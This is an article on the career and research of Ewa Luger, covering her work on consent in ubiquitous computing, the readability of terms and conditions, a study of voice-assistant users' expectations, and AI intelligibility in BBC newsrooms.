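# Ewa Luger: her career and research, from consent to responsible AI

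## Ewa Luger's career from adult education to an Edinburgh chair

Ewa Luger holds the Chair of Human-Data Interaction at Edinburgh College of Art, part of the University of Edinburgh. She studies the social and ethical side of computer systems that run on data about people. In much of this work, she examines whether those people have agreed to the use of their data, and whether they can tell what the system is doing with it. She also co-directs Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a national programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on artificial intelligence.

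Luger's home discipline is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. It borrows from psychology, sociology and design, so an HCI researcher is as likely to interview people as to write software. Her early work deals with ubiquitous computing, also called pervasive computing or ubicomp, which is built into objects and surroundings and often senses people without their attention. An example is a heating system that learns when the house is empty. Human-data interaction, the field in her job title, is the study of how people understand, control and negotiate the use of data about them. Luger was an investigator on a UK research network in this field whose title, as listed on the Institute for Design Informatics' *Ewa Luger* page, ends with the words "Legibility, Agency, Negotiability". These terms roughly mean that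 people should be able to understand the data about them, act on it, and change their minds later.

### Adult education and digital inclusion

Luger's first two degrees were in politics. A profile on The Conversation from the end of her doctoral years lists a BA from De Montfort University and an MA in international relations from the University of Nottingham. The Org's *Ewa Luger* dates the BA to 2007 and the MA to 2007–2009. The Org is an aggregator, so these dates are weak evidence, but if they are right, she took both degrees as a working adult, because she had by then been at NIACE for most of a decade.

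Luger worked at the National Institute of Adult Continuing Education (NIACE), a charity that advocated for adult learners, from 1999 to 2014, according to Edinburgh College of Art. A speaker profile for the Scottish AI Summit gives the end date as 2015. She worked on digital inclusion (giving people the access and skills they need to use digital services) among marginalised communities in England and Wales. Her job was more research than teaching, and according to The New Real's *Ewa Luger*, she carried out research and evaluation studies, some on financial inclusion.

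Luger describes those years in Data-Driven Innovation's *Dr Ewa Luger*, an undated interview in a "Women in Data" series. It dates from 2019 or 2020, because she recommends Caroline Criado Perez's *Invisible Women*, published in March 2019, and says she still consults for Microsoft, which she stopped doing in 2020. She recalls that many of the people she worked with struggled with basic computer skills and relied on intermediaries for essential tasks online. She compares their position to *I, Daniel Blake*, Ken Loach's film about a joiner who has to claim benefits through online forms he cannot use. Technology, she concluded, could be "as much a barrier as an enabler". Somebody who gets a neighbour to fill in a form has probably not read its terms, so this work could have led to her thesis on consent, though Luger does not make that connection in the interview.

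She says she had tired of working to an organisation's agenda and wanted to pursue her own questions. She applied for a doctoral scholarship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds most British computer science. Moving from politics to computing seemed less odd to her than it looks from outside. Politics had trained her to mix methods and disciplines, and research in the charity sector had few of the boundaries that universities put between them. She wanted a field that was open to methods from any discipline, and she says human-computer interaction (HCI) was the obvious choice.

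### Nottingham and Microsoft Research

In 2009 Luger joined the first cohort of the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) at Nottingham. A CDT admits PhD students in yearly groups and trains them together. Her doctorate was in computer science, and in her thesis she examined whether the ways websites obtain consent, already weak online, could carry over to ubiquitous computing. Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger (2009 cohort)* also describes her internship on a series of open data master classes, which Nottingham researchers ran around the country with the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency. Luger's role was to involve charities and public bodies, sectors she already knew.

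Luger was still working for NIACE while she finished her doctorate, according to her profile on The Conversation. So about five of the fifteen years of practice mentioned in her later biographies overlap with her PhD.

By 2013 Luger was a research fellow at Nottingham and was awaiting the viva, or oral examination, for her doctoral thesis. The university awarded the degree in 2014. Her fellowship was in the Mixed Reality Lab, on the Hub of All Things, an EPSRC project on ways for people to store and control their own personal data.

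In September 2014 she became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, while also holding a fellowship at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge. During this period she studied how people got on with conversational agents such as Siri. In the interview she says she could try new methods in the company's Human Experience and Design group, and that she came to understand how a product gets developed and how many factors affect it. This is useful knowledge for someone who studies consent, because the people who decide what a device collects are mostly designers and engineers working to a schedule, even though lawyers may write the terms and conditions. A researcher who has only seen the finished product has to guess how those decisions were made.

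She says she left both NIACE and Microsoft because she wanted to drive her own research. There is no reason to doubt this, although postdoctoral posts are normally temporary and she would probably have had to look for another job before long.

### Edinburgh

In August 2016, Luger took up a Chancellor's Fellowship in digital arts and humanities at the University of Edinburgh. India Education Diary's *University Of Edinburgh early career researchers receive University's most prestigious fellowships*, a reprinted press release about a later intake of 33 fellows, describes the scheme as a five-year tenure track for interdisciplinary researchers. It offers a route to a permanent post at a stage when most academics are on short contracts. Luger valued the freedom, telling her interviewer that a fellow decides what to work on, "when, how and with whom".

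By the time of the interview, she had used that freedom to work on a wide range of projects. One of them, INTUIT, looked at how people with HIV might share health data with clinicians and others. She also distributed funding to other people's projects through the human-data interaction network, worked on consent in wearable devices, and had just begun a study of algorithms in news production. Other people called this work data ethics or AI ethics; she described it as helping to design systems that are fair, do no harm, and can be understood by people. Her stated ambition was for the people who build data systems to handle ethics as a routine part of their work, so that nobody would need to employ an ethicist. She added that academics have usually moved on to another problem by the time that happens.

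Luger kept working with Microsoft after her job there ended, as a consultant ethicist to Microsoft Research from 2016 to 2020. For most of her Chancellor's Fellowship, she was therefore advising a large technology company while studying the kind of products such companies sell. The role gave her access few academics have, but it is also an interest that readers of her work from those years on voice assistants or AI ethics may want to know about.

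Luger was also a fellow of the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Edinburgh was one of the five universities that founded it in 2015. Rhodes (2018) explained in *Turing Institute elects new Fellows* that the academics it elects spend part of their time on its research. Luger remained an Edinburgh employee throughout her fellowship.

Her profiles do not date the fellowship, but it most likely ran until the end of September 2022. She was already a fellow when she gave the interview in 2019 or 2020, and she still was in June 2022, when Horizon CDT's *Alumna Dr Ewa Luger promoted to full professor* announced her promotion. The Bayes Centre, which coordinates Edinburgh's side of the partnership, did not list her among the twelve new Turing fellows due to start on 1 October 2021, so she was most likely a returning fellow in that round. Fellowships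 in the round lasted twelve months, according to the University of Oxford's *Alan Turing Institute announces 2021/22 cohort of Turing Fellows*. Edinburgh College of Art now lists the fellowship among her past posts.

Her role at the Institute for Design Informatics takes more explaining. The institute belongs jointly to Edinburgh College of Art and the university's School of Informatics. Some of its staff design objects and services that run on data, while others study how people use things that somebody else designed. The university set it up as a centre in 2013, a year after the college merged into it, and the centre became an institute in 2018. It had eight academics then and twenty by 2025.

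In 2022 the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) appointed Luger and the philosopher Shannon Vallor to direct the programme now known as BRAID. The Institute for Design Informatics' announcement, *New AHRC grant awarded to Ewa Luger*, described Luger as the institute's co-director. So did her Scottish AI Summit profile, which must have been written before October 2022 because it mentions a project due to begin that month. She no longer holds the post. Her current college profile omits it, and John Vines and Frauke Zeller run the institute.

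The Institute for Design Informatics' *History of Design Informatics* does not list her as a past co-director either. It names Chris Speed and Jon Oberlander as the founding co-directors, followed by Vines from 2021 and Zeller from 2024. Speed gave up the directorship in 2022, two years before Zeller arrived, so Luger may have shared the job with Vines for some of that time, but this is a guess. The sources establish only that she was a co-director at some point in 2022 and later stopped.

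In 2022 she was promoted to full professor, with a personal chair in human-data interaction in the School of Design. Unlike an established chair, a personal chair is created for a particular academic and does not pass to a successor. She had gone from Chancellor's Fellow to professor in six years. In 2020 the university had given her its Chancellor's "Rising Star" award for research and impact. She also took on a good deal of administration. She coordinated the design school's entry to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each university gets, and served as the college's director of research innovation and as deputy director of research at the Edinburgh Futures Institute, another of the university's interdisciplinary centres.

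Luger now co-directs a doctoral training centre herself. The Institute for Design Informatics won the funding in 2023, and the centre is due to train 50 to 60 PhD students by 2032. They will study responsible natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. Luger has also helped to organise Conversations, a yearly international workshop on chatbot research, since 2015.

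### Advisory work and research funding

Governments and companies have asked Luger for advice. According to her Institute for Design Informatics profile, *Ewa Luger*, she belongs to the College of Experts of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), a pool of outside specialists the UK ministry can call on. The profile also lists her on the leadership council of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. She was on the steering group that developed the Scottish government's AI strategy, according to REPHRAIN, a UK research centre on online harms and privacy, and she later joined the leadership circle of the Scottish AI Alliance, which delivers the strategy. She has also served on a World Economic Forum taskforce about data intermediaries, organisations that manage data on other people's behalf.

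Her corporate work beyond Microsoft included sitting on an expert group on algorithms and the public interest at Facebook (now Meta). She has also worked with Tesco and Samsung on staff development, and with the Data and Marketing Association, a trade body, on a programme about the value of data. These roles are listed in biographies that don't include what she advised or whether anyone acted on it.

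The totals given for her research funding also differ widely. Edinburgh College of Art lists her as an investigator on projects worth over £28 million since 2016. The Institute for Design Informatics gives over £40 million, with the same starting year and the same five funders, and Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger* repeats the higher figure. The doctoral training centre probably explains the difference, because the institute counts it among her projects, while the college leaves it off its project list and mentions her co-directorship elsewhere on the page. The Scottish AI Summit profile gives a third figure, over £15 million, which covers only her projects running in 2022.

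These totals appear to include the full value of each project on which Luger was an investigator, whatever her share of it. An investigator is anyone a grant names as responsible for part of the research, so Luger was not free to spend these sums as she liked. BRAID, which she runs jointly with Vallor, is worth £15.9 million. Counted in full, it would make up more than half of the college's £28 million.

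## Consent: the Nottingham research and the test with designers

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, understanding what they are agreeing to. The idea is most familiar from medicine, where a surgeon explains an operation and its risks before the patient signs a form. The signature means little if the patient could not follow the explanation or could not refuse. When people consent to the use of their data, they also need a way to change their minds, because the use continues long after they sign.

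Websites ask for consent with a long document and a box to tick. This procedure is weak, but it happens at a clear moment, when the person is looking at a screen, knows that a company is asking for something, and cannot continue without clicking. Ubiquitous computing often has no such moment. Whoever installs a self-learning heating system may accept terms on a phone, but the system then senses everybody in the house for years, including children, lodgers and guests who never saw the terms or did anything that could count as agreeing. If it kept stopping to ask them, people would have to think about the system, and its main attraction is that they don't have to.

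Luger took up this problem in her doctoral thesis, *Consent reconsidered* (2014). She had presented the project under the same title at the UbiComp doctoral colloquium in 2012, and she published studies with her Nottingham colleagues alongside the thesis.

### Scoring the small print

One of these studies dealt with consent in its existing form. For *Consent for all* (2013), Luger, Stuart Moran and Tom Rodden scored the terms and conditions of UK energy suppliers with a readability formula called SMOG, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook. G. Harry McLaughlin published the formula in 1969, and it is widely used to check health leaflets. It estimates the years of education a reader needs from the number of long words, meaning words of three or more syllables:

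SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

Suppose a contract has 144 long words in 30 sentences. The square root of 144 is 12, and 1.0430 × 12 + 3.1291 is about 15.6, so a reader would need between fifteen and sixteen years of education. Long sentences also raise the score, because they have room for more long words.

The energy suppliers' terms were "far beyond what a functionally literate adult could be expected to understand". That line appeared six years later in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), an evidence review for the UK government's business ministry. Energy was a good choice of industry because households can hardly do without gas and electricity, so most customers will accept the terms whether they understand them or not.

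The team also built Literatin, a browser plug-in that scores a company's terms and compares them with well-known books. The press covered it in autumn 2013, when Google was about to change its terms of service. Quartz's *Google's new terms of service are harder to read than Beowulf* gave scores that Richard Mortier, a computer science lecturer at Nottingham, had obtained with the plug-in. The figures in the last column below are calculated backwards from those scores, using the full formula.

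| Text | SMOG score | Long words per 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's terms | 19.39 | about 243 |
| Windows Live's terms | just over 17 | about 177 |
| Google's revised terms | 15.48 | about 140 |
| *The Iliad* and *Les Misérables* | 15.3 | about 136 |
| *Beowulf* | 13.9 | about 107 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | roughly 12 | about 72 |

Luger told the reporter that terms scoring around 12 would be accessible to about 85% of the English population. Google's terms were inaccessible to 43% of adults, according to the plug-in, and the company would have had to cut its long words by half to score 12. She thought Google wanted its terms to work. Luger, who had by then spent more than a decade in adult education, said people outside the field of literacy don't necessarily realise that "a lot of people don't understand complex words".

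The percentages should be read with some caution. On McLaughlin's scale a score of 15.48 means several years of university, but Quartz equates it with the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at 16. The ranking of the texts is more reliable than any claim about how many people can read them, but it reflects only the length of words and sentences, so "information" counts as a harder word than "lien".

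These limits mattered more after the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires UK consumer contracts to be in plain and intelligible language. Regulators must do a lot of work to decide whether a contract meets that standard, and courts face difficult judgments. Conklin, Hyde and Parente therefore asked whether reading scores could help in *Assessing plain and intelligible language in the Consumer Rights Act* (2019).

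A larger difficulty is that hardly anybody reads the terms. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a study of American households that made 131,729 visits to software retailers' websites in 2007 and opened the licence agreement on 63 of them. It also cites an estimate that reading privacy policies would take an American about 200 hours a year. In an online experiment with 9,953 people, 9.4% opened the terms of a mock website. A message saying that reading them would take less than five minutes raised this to 19.8%.

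Mortier objected to the all-or-nothing choice as well as the wording. He told the reporter that users who do not click to agree get no service. He wanted consent to come in degrees, with proper support for withdrawing it, and simpler terms would not provide either.

### From guidelines to a card game

Luger and Rodden had meanwhile interviewed experts for *An informed view on consent for UbiComp* (2013). Luger later cited it to support the point that terms and conditions do not help users understand what they are agreeing to. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp* (2014), Moran, Luger and Rodden called existing methods outdated and briefly introduced several new ones. The five-page paper's keywords include animation, notification and readability.

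In a 2014 pilot, Luger tried a set of consent guidelines on two small focus groups of designers of pervasive systems. The designers clearly valued consent, but their practice did not match their intentions. This raised serious doubts about whether purely ethical guidelines could ever influence a system during its design. Two focus groups are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they gave Luger a reason to try something other than guidelines.

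Luger and her colleagues turned to data protection law in *Playing the Legal Card* (2015). The European Union was then debating a draft of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would require organisations to build privacy into their systems from the start. Such laws set out principles and penalties but don't tell a designer what to make. Luger, by then at Microsoft Research, worked with Rodden, the legal researcher Lachlan Urquhart and Michael Golembewski, who had designed ideation cards, decks of prompts that design teams use to come up with ideas.

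The researchers first surveyed seven legal academics in the UK about four parts of the draft: notifying people of data breaches, explicit informed consent, the "right to be forgotten", and privacy by design. They used the answers to write five regulation cards. Of another thirty cards, ten described systems to build, ten described the users to build them for, and ten described practical constraints such as low cost. One system card described a tool that would let parents and teachers track truants by location.

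Twenty-one designers with one to sixteen years' experience then played in four groups of five or six. Only five had a working knowledge of data protection law, and one of those was a privacy specialist. Each group drew its cards blind and laid them face down. It had 30 minutes from when it turned over its system card. It turned over the user card after five minutes, the constraints after ten and the regulation cards after fifteen, which left fifteen minutes to deal with the law.

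Keeping the regulation cards until last was the cleverest part of the design, because any earlier discussion of data protection had come from the designers themselves. If a group only raised the subject after the fifteenth minute, the cards had probably prompted it. The order also copied a common situation at work, where legal requirements arrive after the team has settled on an idea.

### The bracelet and the car

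The first group was the most experienced and consisted mostly of HCI specialists. It had to design an always-on health device that would send live body data to the cloud, and its user card read "everyone". One member immediately declared the product a failure. Since the group could not assume anything about the user, it looked for something each wearer could adapt, and came up with a charm bracelet. Each bead stands for a type of data. A wearer shares her heart rate by clipping on the heart-rate bead and stops sharing it by taking the bead off. She can also choose the situations in which a bead works.

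When the group turned over the explicit consent card, it already had an answer. Clipping on a bead is a deliberate act, it covers one kind of data, and the wearer can see at any time what she has agreed to. This solves much of the problem of the missing moment, because she can consent and withdraw as often as she likes without reading anything. The beads help less with the group's other regulation card, the right to be forgotten. Taking one off stops new data from leaving the bracelet, but somebody still has to delete what is already in the cloud.

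The third group, four systems architects and an engineer, drew a car for ex-offenders or people on probation, which would take over when it sensed bad driving. The group did not consider consent until it turned over the consent card. The group then suggested projecting the information onto the windscreen when the driver sat down, and treating the start of the engine as agreement. After some discussion one of them said, "We’ve just designed the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions haven’t we?", and everyone laughed.

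He was right. The driver would face a text she hadn't asked for just when she wanted to drive, and she could refuse only by leaving the car where it was. That might be even worse than a tick box. But the group recognised the problem within minutes and saw that it needed to think more creatively, which is the best evidence in the study that the cards could change how designers thought.

Luger and colleagues found the strongest divide between systems architects and programmers on one side and HCI specialists on the other. The architects tended to see data protection as somebody else's job. One said that "you always think of regulation as an afterthought". Three of the four groups discussed protecting users' data from the first card onwards, but the car group did so only when it reached the regulation cards. It had already decided to store data inside the car, but to protect the company, which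 could not tell the police where an ex-offender was if it did not know. Two of the other groups also favoured local storage, but to give users time to look at their data and decide what to release.

The divide was not quite this neat. Three participants gave both HCI and systems architecture as their specialism. The architect who called regulation an afterthought also defended it, comparing it to the law on seatbelts, which protects people from their own bad decisions. HCI specialists paid attention to users but did not always judge them well. The second group, designing shopping cameras for people over 65, assumed that these users would be frail and forgetful. It decided that data collection should switch on automatically in a shop and off again at home. That might well suit some older people, but it means that users don't make the decision themselves.

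### What the legal experts doubted

Several of the legal academics in the survey had little faith in informed consent, which the cards were meant to support. They called it "illusory" and too fixed for a world in which uses of data and people's attitudes keep changing. One wrote that ticking a box or agreeing to an unread policy is not informed consent. According to another comment, the issue is often the lack of control over data collection rather than consent.

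The researchers' consent card partly addressed these criticisms. It described consent as fluid and negotiated, and left its form open, which answers the complaint that consent is too fixed. The objection about control is harder to answer, since an organisation can ask politely and repeatedly and still collect far more than it needs. The bracelet meets this objection because removing a bead stops the flow of data. The windscreen notice does not, and better wording would not change that. This evidence suggests that consent is worth designing for when the act of consenting also operates the system, but the experts' word "illusory" seems fair when it only records that somebody agreed.

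Another expert warned against turning debates about ethics and law into "mere software design issues". The warning applies to the premise of the study, because a designer using the cards can improve how a truancy tracker asks for consent but is in a poor position to say that a government department should not track truants.

The workshops were also small, and each group drew different cards. The HCI group had the most experience, a card demanding a high level of user control, and only one constraint card where the others had two. Any of these could have helped to produce the bracelet. The car group assumed its users would reoffend, which may have made its members think about liability sooner. With only one group per combination, nobody can separate the effect of the designers' training from the effect of the cards they drew. All four groups later ranked the regulation cards second in importance,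 after the system and user cards, but they had just spent fifteen minutes on the regulation cards. The study did not follow up with the designers once they were back at their jobs. In the workshops they described data protection through design as "lovely in theory" but unrealistic.

The participants wanted more detail on the cards, particularly about breaches, and thought the deck would be most useful in training or early design meetings. The researchers released it under a Creative Commons licence for others to develop. A successor, the Information Privacy Cards, followed within about a year. The Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training records two seminars with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, in January 2016, and a partner project hosted at New York University. Urquhart examined the role of technology designers in regulation in his doctoral thesis,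 *Towards user centric regulation* (2017).

### The law that followed

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The cards were based on the 2012 draft, which defined all consent as "explicit". The final text requires an "unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, through a statement or a clear affirmative action, and reserves explicit consent for certain cases such as health data. Starting a car would probably fail even this lower standard, since a driver who turns the key gives no clear sign of what she thinks about her data. The bracelet handles health data, so it would still need explicit consent. European regulators take this to mean an express statement, so a bead might need a confirmation on a phone the first time. But the adopted law also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and few designs would meet that rule better than a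 bead.

The draft regulation gave organisations 24 hours to report a data breach, a deadline one participant had found "quite scary". The adopted version gives them 72 hours to tell the regulator, and they must inform the people affected only if the breach is likely to put those people at high risk. Both versions place the duty to design for data protection on the organisation that controls the data. *Playing the Legal Card* opens by predicting that the law would hold designers themselves accountable, but the adopted regulation only encourages the makers of products to take data protection into account.

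### Consent when the sensor is on somebody else's face

The law has not resolved the problems with consent even on websites, where there is a clear moment to ask for it. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) built automated tools to study consent pop-ups on the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 31 countries, and describe compliance and ethical problems that persist despite regulators' efforts. Meanwhile, sensing devices have become ordinary consumer goods. Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera in the frame, have sold more than two million units.

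Windl, Laboda and Mayer (2025), in *Designing Effective Consent Mechanisms for Spontaneous Interactions in Augmented Reality*, looked at glasses that overlay information on what the wearer sees. Such glasses could prompt thousands of brief interactions a day, many of them over before the wearer could open a privacy policy. They ran two focus groups with 17 people to work out when these interactions would use private data, and then asked 11 privacy experts to help design ways to consent. Their suggestions included sliders, icons in the wearer's field of view and a "privacy belt", a wearable device like the charm bracelet that experts had suggested ten years earlier for much the same problem.

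Designers in Luger's 2015 workshops also suggested building "windows for consent" into a system. A similar idea appears in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, which describes a framework that spreads consent over four stages: setting up the device, prompts in context, continuing control and later review.

All of this works best for the person who owns the device. The bracelet's wearer was the source of the data and also had the beads, but a passer-by in front of camera glasses has no similar control. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers in China and 293 bystanders who might be recorded. The bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and a stronger right to be asked beforehand, than wearers were willing to give them. In sensitive settings, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take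 some defensive action. They were responding to imagined scenarios, so they may do less in practice, particularly if they don't notice the small recording light.

Wang and colleagues then had 20 people, a mix of HCI researchers and experienced users, assess twelve technical remedies. Tools that let bystanders refuse to be recorded also required effort from them. A bystander may have to put on a marker before leaving home or make a gesture at every pair of glasses, and then hope that the manufacturer has chosen to respect it. The researchers therefore recommend different protections for different places. In public spaces, recording should be easy to notice, and in semi-public ones, people should negotiate it. In the most sensitive places, protection should be automatic, so that nobody has to ask for consent or give it, even though this leaves people with less say.

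## Intelligibility: what people understand of the systems they use

Intelligibility is how well a person can tell what a system does, what it can do and why. It matters for consent, because people can't knowingly agree to something they don't understand, but it also matters after they have agreed. Somebody who misjudges a system may trust it with a job it can't do, or never discover a job it does well.

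Transparency, by contrast, means disclosing how a system works or what data it holds, and a company can disclose a great deal without anyone understanding it. A customer who received every record a supermarket held about her would have thousands of rows of data and probably no idea what the supermarket did with them. *What is Human-Data Interaction?*, an introduction from the HDI Network, a research network that Luger helped to run, describes full disclosure of this kind as overwhelming. People need the information in a form they can follow, which the energy contracts that Luger scored at Nottingham also failed to provide.

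### Norman's two gulfs

Donald Norman, an American design researcher, described two gaps between a person and a device. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the device do what the person wants, such as finding which dial on an unfamiliar washing machine gives a cool wash. A clear label on the dial narrows this gulf. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what the device has done, such as whether the machine has accepted the setting. A display showing the temperature narrows it.

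A screen shows its menus and buttons, but someone using a voice assistant on a phone has to guess what it will accept, then judge from a short spoken reply whether it interpreted the request correctly. Luger studied this problem at Microsoft Research with her colleague Abigail Sellen. They presented the results in *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction.

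### Fourteen people and their phones

Apple had launched Siri in 2011 and Google had launched Google Now in 2012, but researchers had mostly studied conversational agents in laboratories or built them for a single purpose, such as guiding museum visitors. Luger and Sellen wanted to study everyday use. Between November 2014 and February 2015 they interviewed 14 people by telephone or Skype, for between 20 and 49 minutes each. All considered themselves regular users and had used an agent for at least a month. Ten used Siri and five used Google Now, including two who used both. One used Microsoft's Cortana, which she got by switching her phone to American settings because it had not yet reached Britain.

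The interviewees mostly asked for simple things, above all the weather and reminders. They wanted to keep their hands free while they cycled, drove or looked after children. Many began with ordinary sentences, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and cut them down until something worked. They also slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation and even changed their accents. The users had to bridge this gulf of execution themselves.

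Half of the participants said they did not know what their agent could do. Some assumed it could do very little, while others found the possibilities too many to explore. "The things it can do are so broad that I just feel lost", said a consultant whom the paper calls Dan. Most were also unsure whether the agent learned from them, so they could not tell whether a better result came from the software or from how they had reworded their request.

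After Siri had failed at an important task a few times, usually between two and six, users stopped expecting it to succeed and kept it for basic jobs like reminders. Sarah, a magazine editor who supplied the comparison in the paper's title, recalled giving it the benefit of the doubt before deciding "no, you’re always going to be rubbish". Many users would not let an agent make phone calls because they feared it would ring the wrong person, and everybody wanted to check complex tasks on the screen, which defeats the purpose of a hands-free device.

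Less technical users tended to expect more at the start and were more likely to blame themselves when something went wrong. Some reported feeling stupid or slow. Those who knew more about computing expected less, blamed the technology and tried again with different wording. Rob, a data analyst, was forgiving because he knew how hard voice recognition was. Most of the 14 participants had professional jobs and all used technology every day, so the adults Luger had worked with at NIACE would probably have fared worse. A user who thinks she chose the wrong words also has no reason to complain, so the manufacturer doesn't learn of the fault.

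### What the jokes promised

All but one of the participants had started by playing with their agent, often by asking for the jokes its designers had built in. They learned how the interface worked this way, and playing usually led to longer use. But the jokes also made the agent seem to understand conversation, and it failed to do so when someone asked for something useful. Denise, an account manager, found that Siri "nailed the jokes" but couldn't follow her requests. Luger and Sellen concluded that humour drew people in but raised expectations the system could not meet.

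This is plausible, but their evidence for it is mixed. They say that Google Now users, who treated it as a voice-operated search tool and never called it "he" or "she", had more accurate expectations than Siri users. But only three participants used Google Now alone, and two of them do not fit this pattern. Dan felt lost, and Emily, a regional manager, said the product had never met her high expectations, even after she lowered them. So people could expect too much even of an agent that made few jokes. Being invited to speak may have been enough to raise their expectations, since most people are used to talking with other people.

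Luger and Sellen made four suggestions to designers. An agent should reveal how intelligent it is, so that people can form realistic expectations. Designers should reconsider what its jokes imply, and perhaps use humour to help people judge its abilities. The agent should show its capabilities and limits during normal use as well as when it has visibly failed. Its feedback should also suit people whose hands and eyes are busy, so it should not respond to a difficult question by showing a page of search results. This last suggestion is the most practical, because it rules out a specific behaviour. The others describe goals for a design, and the paper does not test any design that meets them.

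The sample was small and self-selected, with 14 people recruited through a call on email and social media. Nine were men and twelve were British. Because everyone had to be a regular user, the study left out people who had tried Siri for a week and given up, so it may understate how often these products disappointed people. Luger and Sellen acknowledge the shortage of women but say they found no meaningful differences between the sexes. This is hard to accept given their own finding that four of the five women said their agent could not reliably recognise their voice, while the men had less consistent trouble. Five women are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference deserved a follow-up.

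Both researchers also worked for Microsoft, whose assistant Cortana competed with Siri. There is little sign that this shaped the results. Cortana sang songs on request, so the criticism of jokes applies equally to it.

The study's description of the technology is now out of date. Allan, a PhD student, asked Siri about the day's weather and then about tomorrow, and it offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Current assistants can follow a long conversation, carry out tasks with many steps and understand ordinary sentences, which removes much of the gulf of execution. This helps less when people don't know what to ask, because an empty text box shows no more of what a system can do than Siri's microphone did.

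### Legibility, agency and negotiability

At Edinburgh, Luger took up the same problem in systems that people do not deliberately operate. A phone user knows she is talking to Siri, but a bank can build a profile of a customer from her data without her noticing. *Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2015) proposed studying such relationships as a field of its own, with legibility, agency and negotiability as its themes. Luger was not one of its five authors, but two of them worked at Nottingham, her old university.

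The HDI Network defines the three principles more exactly. Legibility means presenting the collection and use of data in a form people can understand. Agency means designing a system so that people can change how it collects and uses data about them. Negotiability means helping people deal with whoever receives the data to change how the recipient uses it. Suppose the bank cuts a customer's credit card limit because of her profile. Legibility would let her see which purchases counted against her, agency would let her stop an app from passing on her spending, and negotiability would help her get the bank to use the profile differently.

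Agency and negotiability both depend on legibility, because people cannot sensibly change what they do not understand. But legibility is not enough, since a customer may understand why the bank cut her limit and still be unable to do anything about it. According to the network's introduction, people also need meaningful choices. In these terms, the charm bracelet from Luger's consent workshops gave its wearer agency but little negotiability.

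Matthew Chalmers of the University of Glasgow led the EPSRC-funded network. In a 2018 talk at Cambridge, *New projects in human-data interaction*, he named Luger as one of four co-investigators. Design Informatics' *Network Plus in Human Data Interaction* lists the BBC, Microsoft Research, the NHS and the National Learning and Work Institute, the successor to NIACE, among the partners. The network's first funding call, on AI and public trust, paid for four projects, according to the HDI Network's *Projects funded by first call*. One dealt with children's rights and software that infers emotions, and another with what the public understands about online content moderation.

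Luger led the theme on ethics and data. The HDI Network's *Ethics and Data* starts from the observation that engineers have to turn a social problem into a technical one before they can build anything, and that this changes the problem. Consent by tick box is one of its examples.

The three principles are advice to designers, so they help most when the organisation behind a system wants people to understand and influence it. The HDI Network recognised this weakness. Its *Surveillance / Resistance*, which introduces a theme led by Chalmers and Alan Munro, points out that work in the field generally assumes somebody can put at least one of the principles into effect. The theme looked instead at how to design for resistance to surveillance. *Human-Data Interaction through Design* (2021), a workshop paper for CHI, also called for refining the principles so that they could lead to practical responses.

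### Guesswork at the BBC

Luger's longest workplace study of intelligibility was at the BBC. The project, Intelligible Cloud and Edge AI (ICE-AI), ran from September 2019 to May 2022 and was funded by PETRAS, a national research centre for the security of internet-connected devices. Journalists have reason to understand AI, since they use it to produce the news and have to explain it to the public. PETRAS's *AI & Journalism* (2022), a briefing from the project, lists software that transcribes interviews, suggests headlines, recommends stories and moderates readers' comments. According to the briefing, most journalists know little about such tools and want more training than their employers provide.

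For *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022), Luger worked with Bronwyn Jones, a researcher at Edinburgh, and Rhianne Jones of the BBC. They analysed documents to establish where the BBC used AI in news production, and interviewed fourteen journalists about how they made sense of it. AI was spreading through the newsroom faster than the journalists were coming to understand it, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge with guesswork and imagination. Luger and her colleagues warned that this could leave journalists unable to question what a system produced or influence how the newsroom used it, and could also weaken their reporting on AI.

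The BBC journalists were in some ways worse placed than the Siri users. Sarah knew that she was using an agent and could see when it failed. PETRAS notes that it is not always obvious which systems contain AI, so a journalist may use it in a familiar program without knowing. When Siri got a reminder wrong, the user typed it in herself, but a newsroom that cannot explain why its software promoted one story over another will struggle to account for its editorial decisions. This matters particularly at the BBC, because the public pays for it and holds it to high standards of impartiality.

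Luger's recommendations changed with the setting. In 2016 all her suggestions were for designers. Jones and colleagues instead recommended that public broadcasters build understanding among individuals, across the organisation and in the wider community, and they treated intelligibility as a social and cultural problem as well as a technical one. This makes sense for an organisation that buys some of its software from companies it does not control. But training could become a substitute for better tools, and journalists could end up responsible for understanding systems that nobody designed to be understood.

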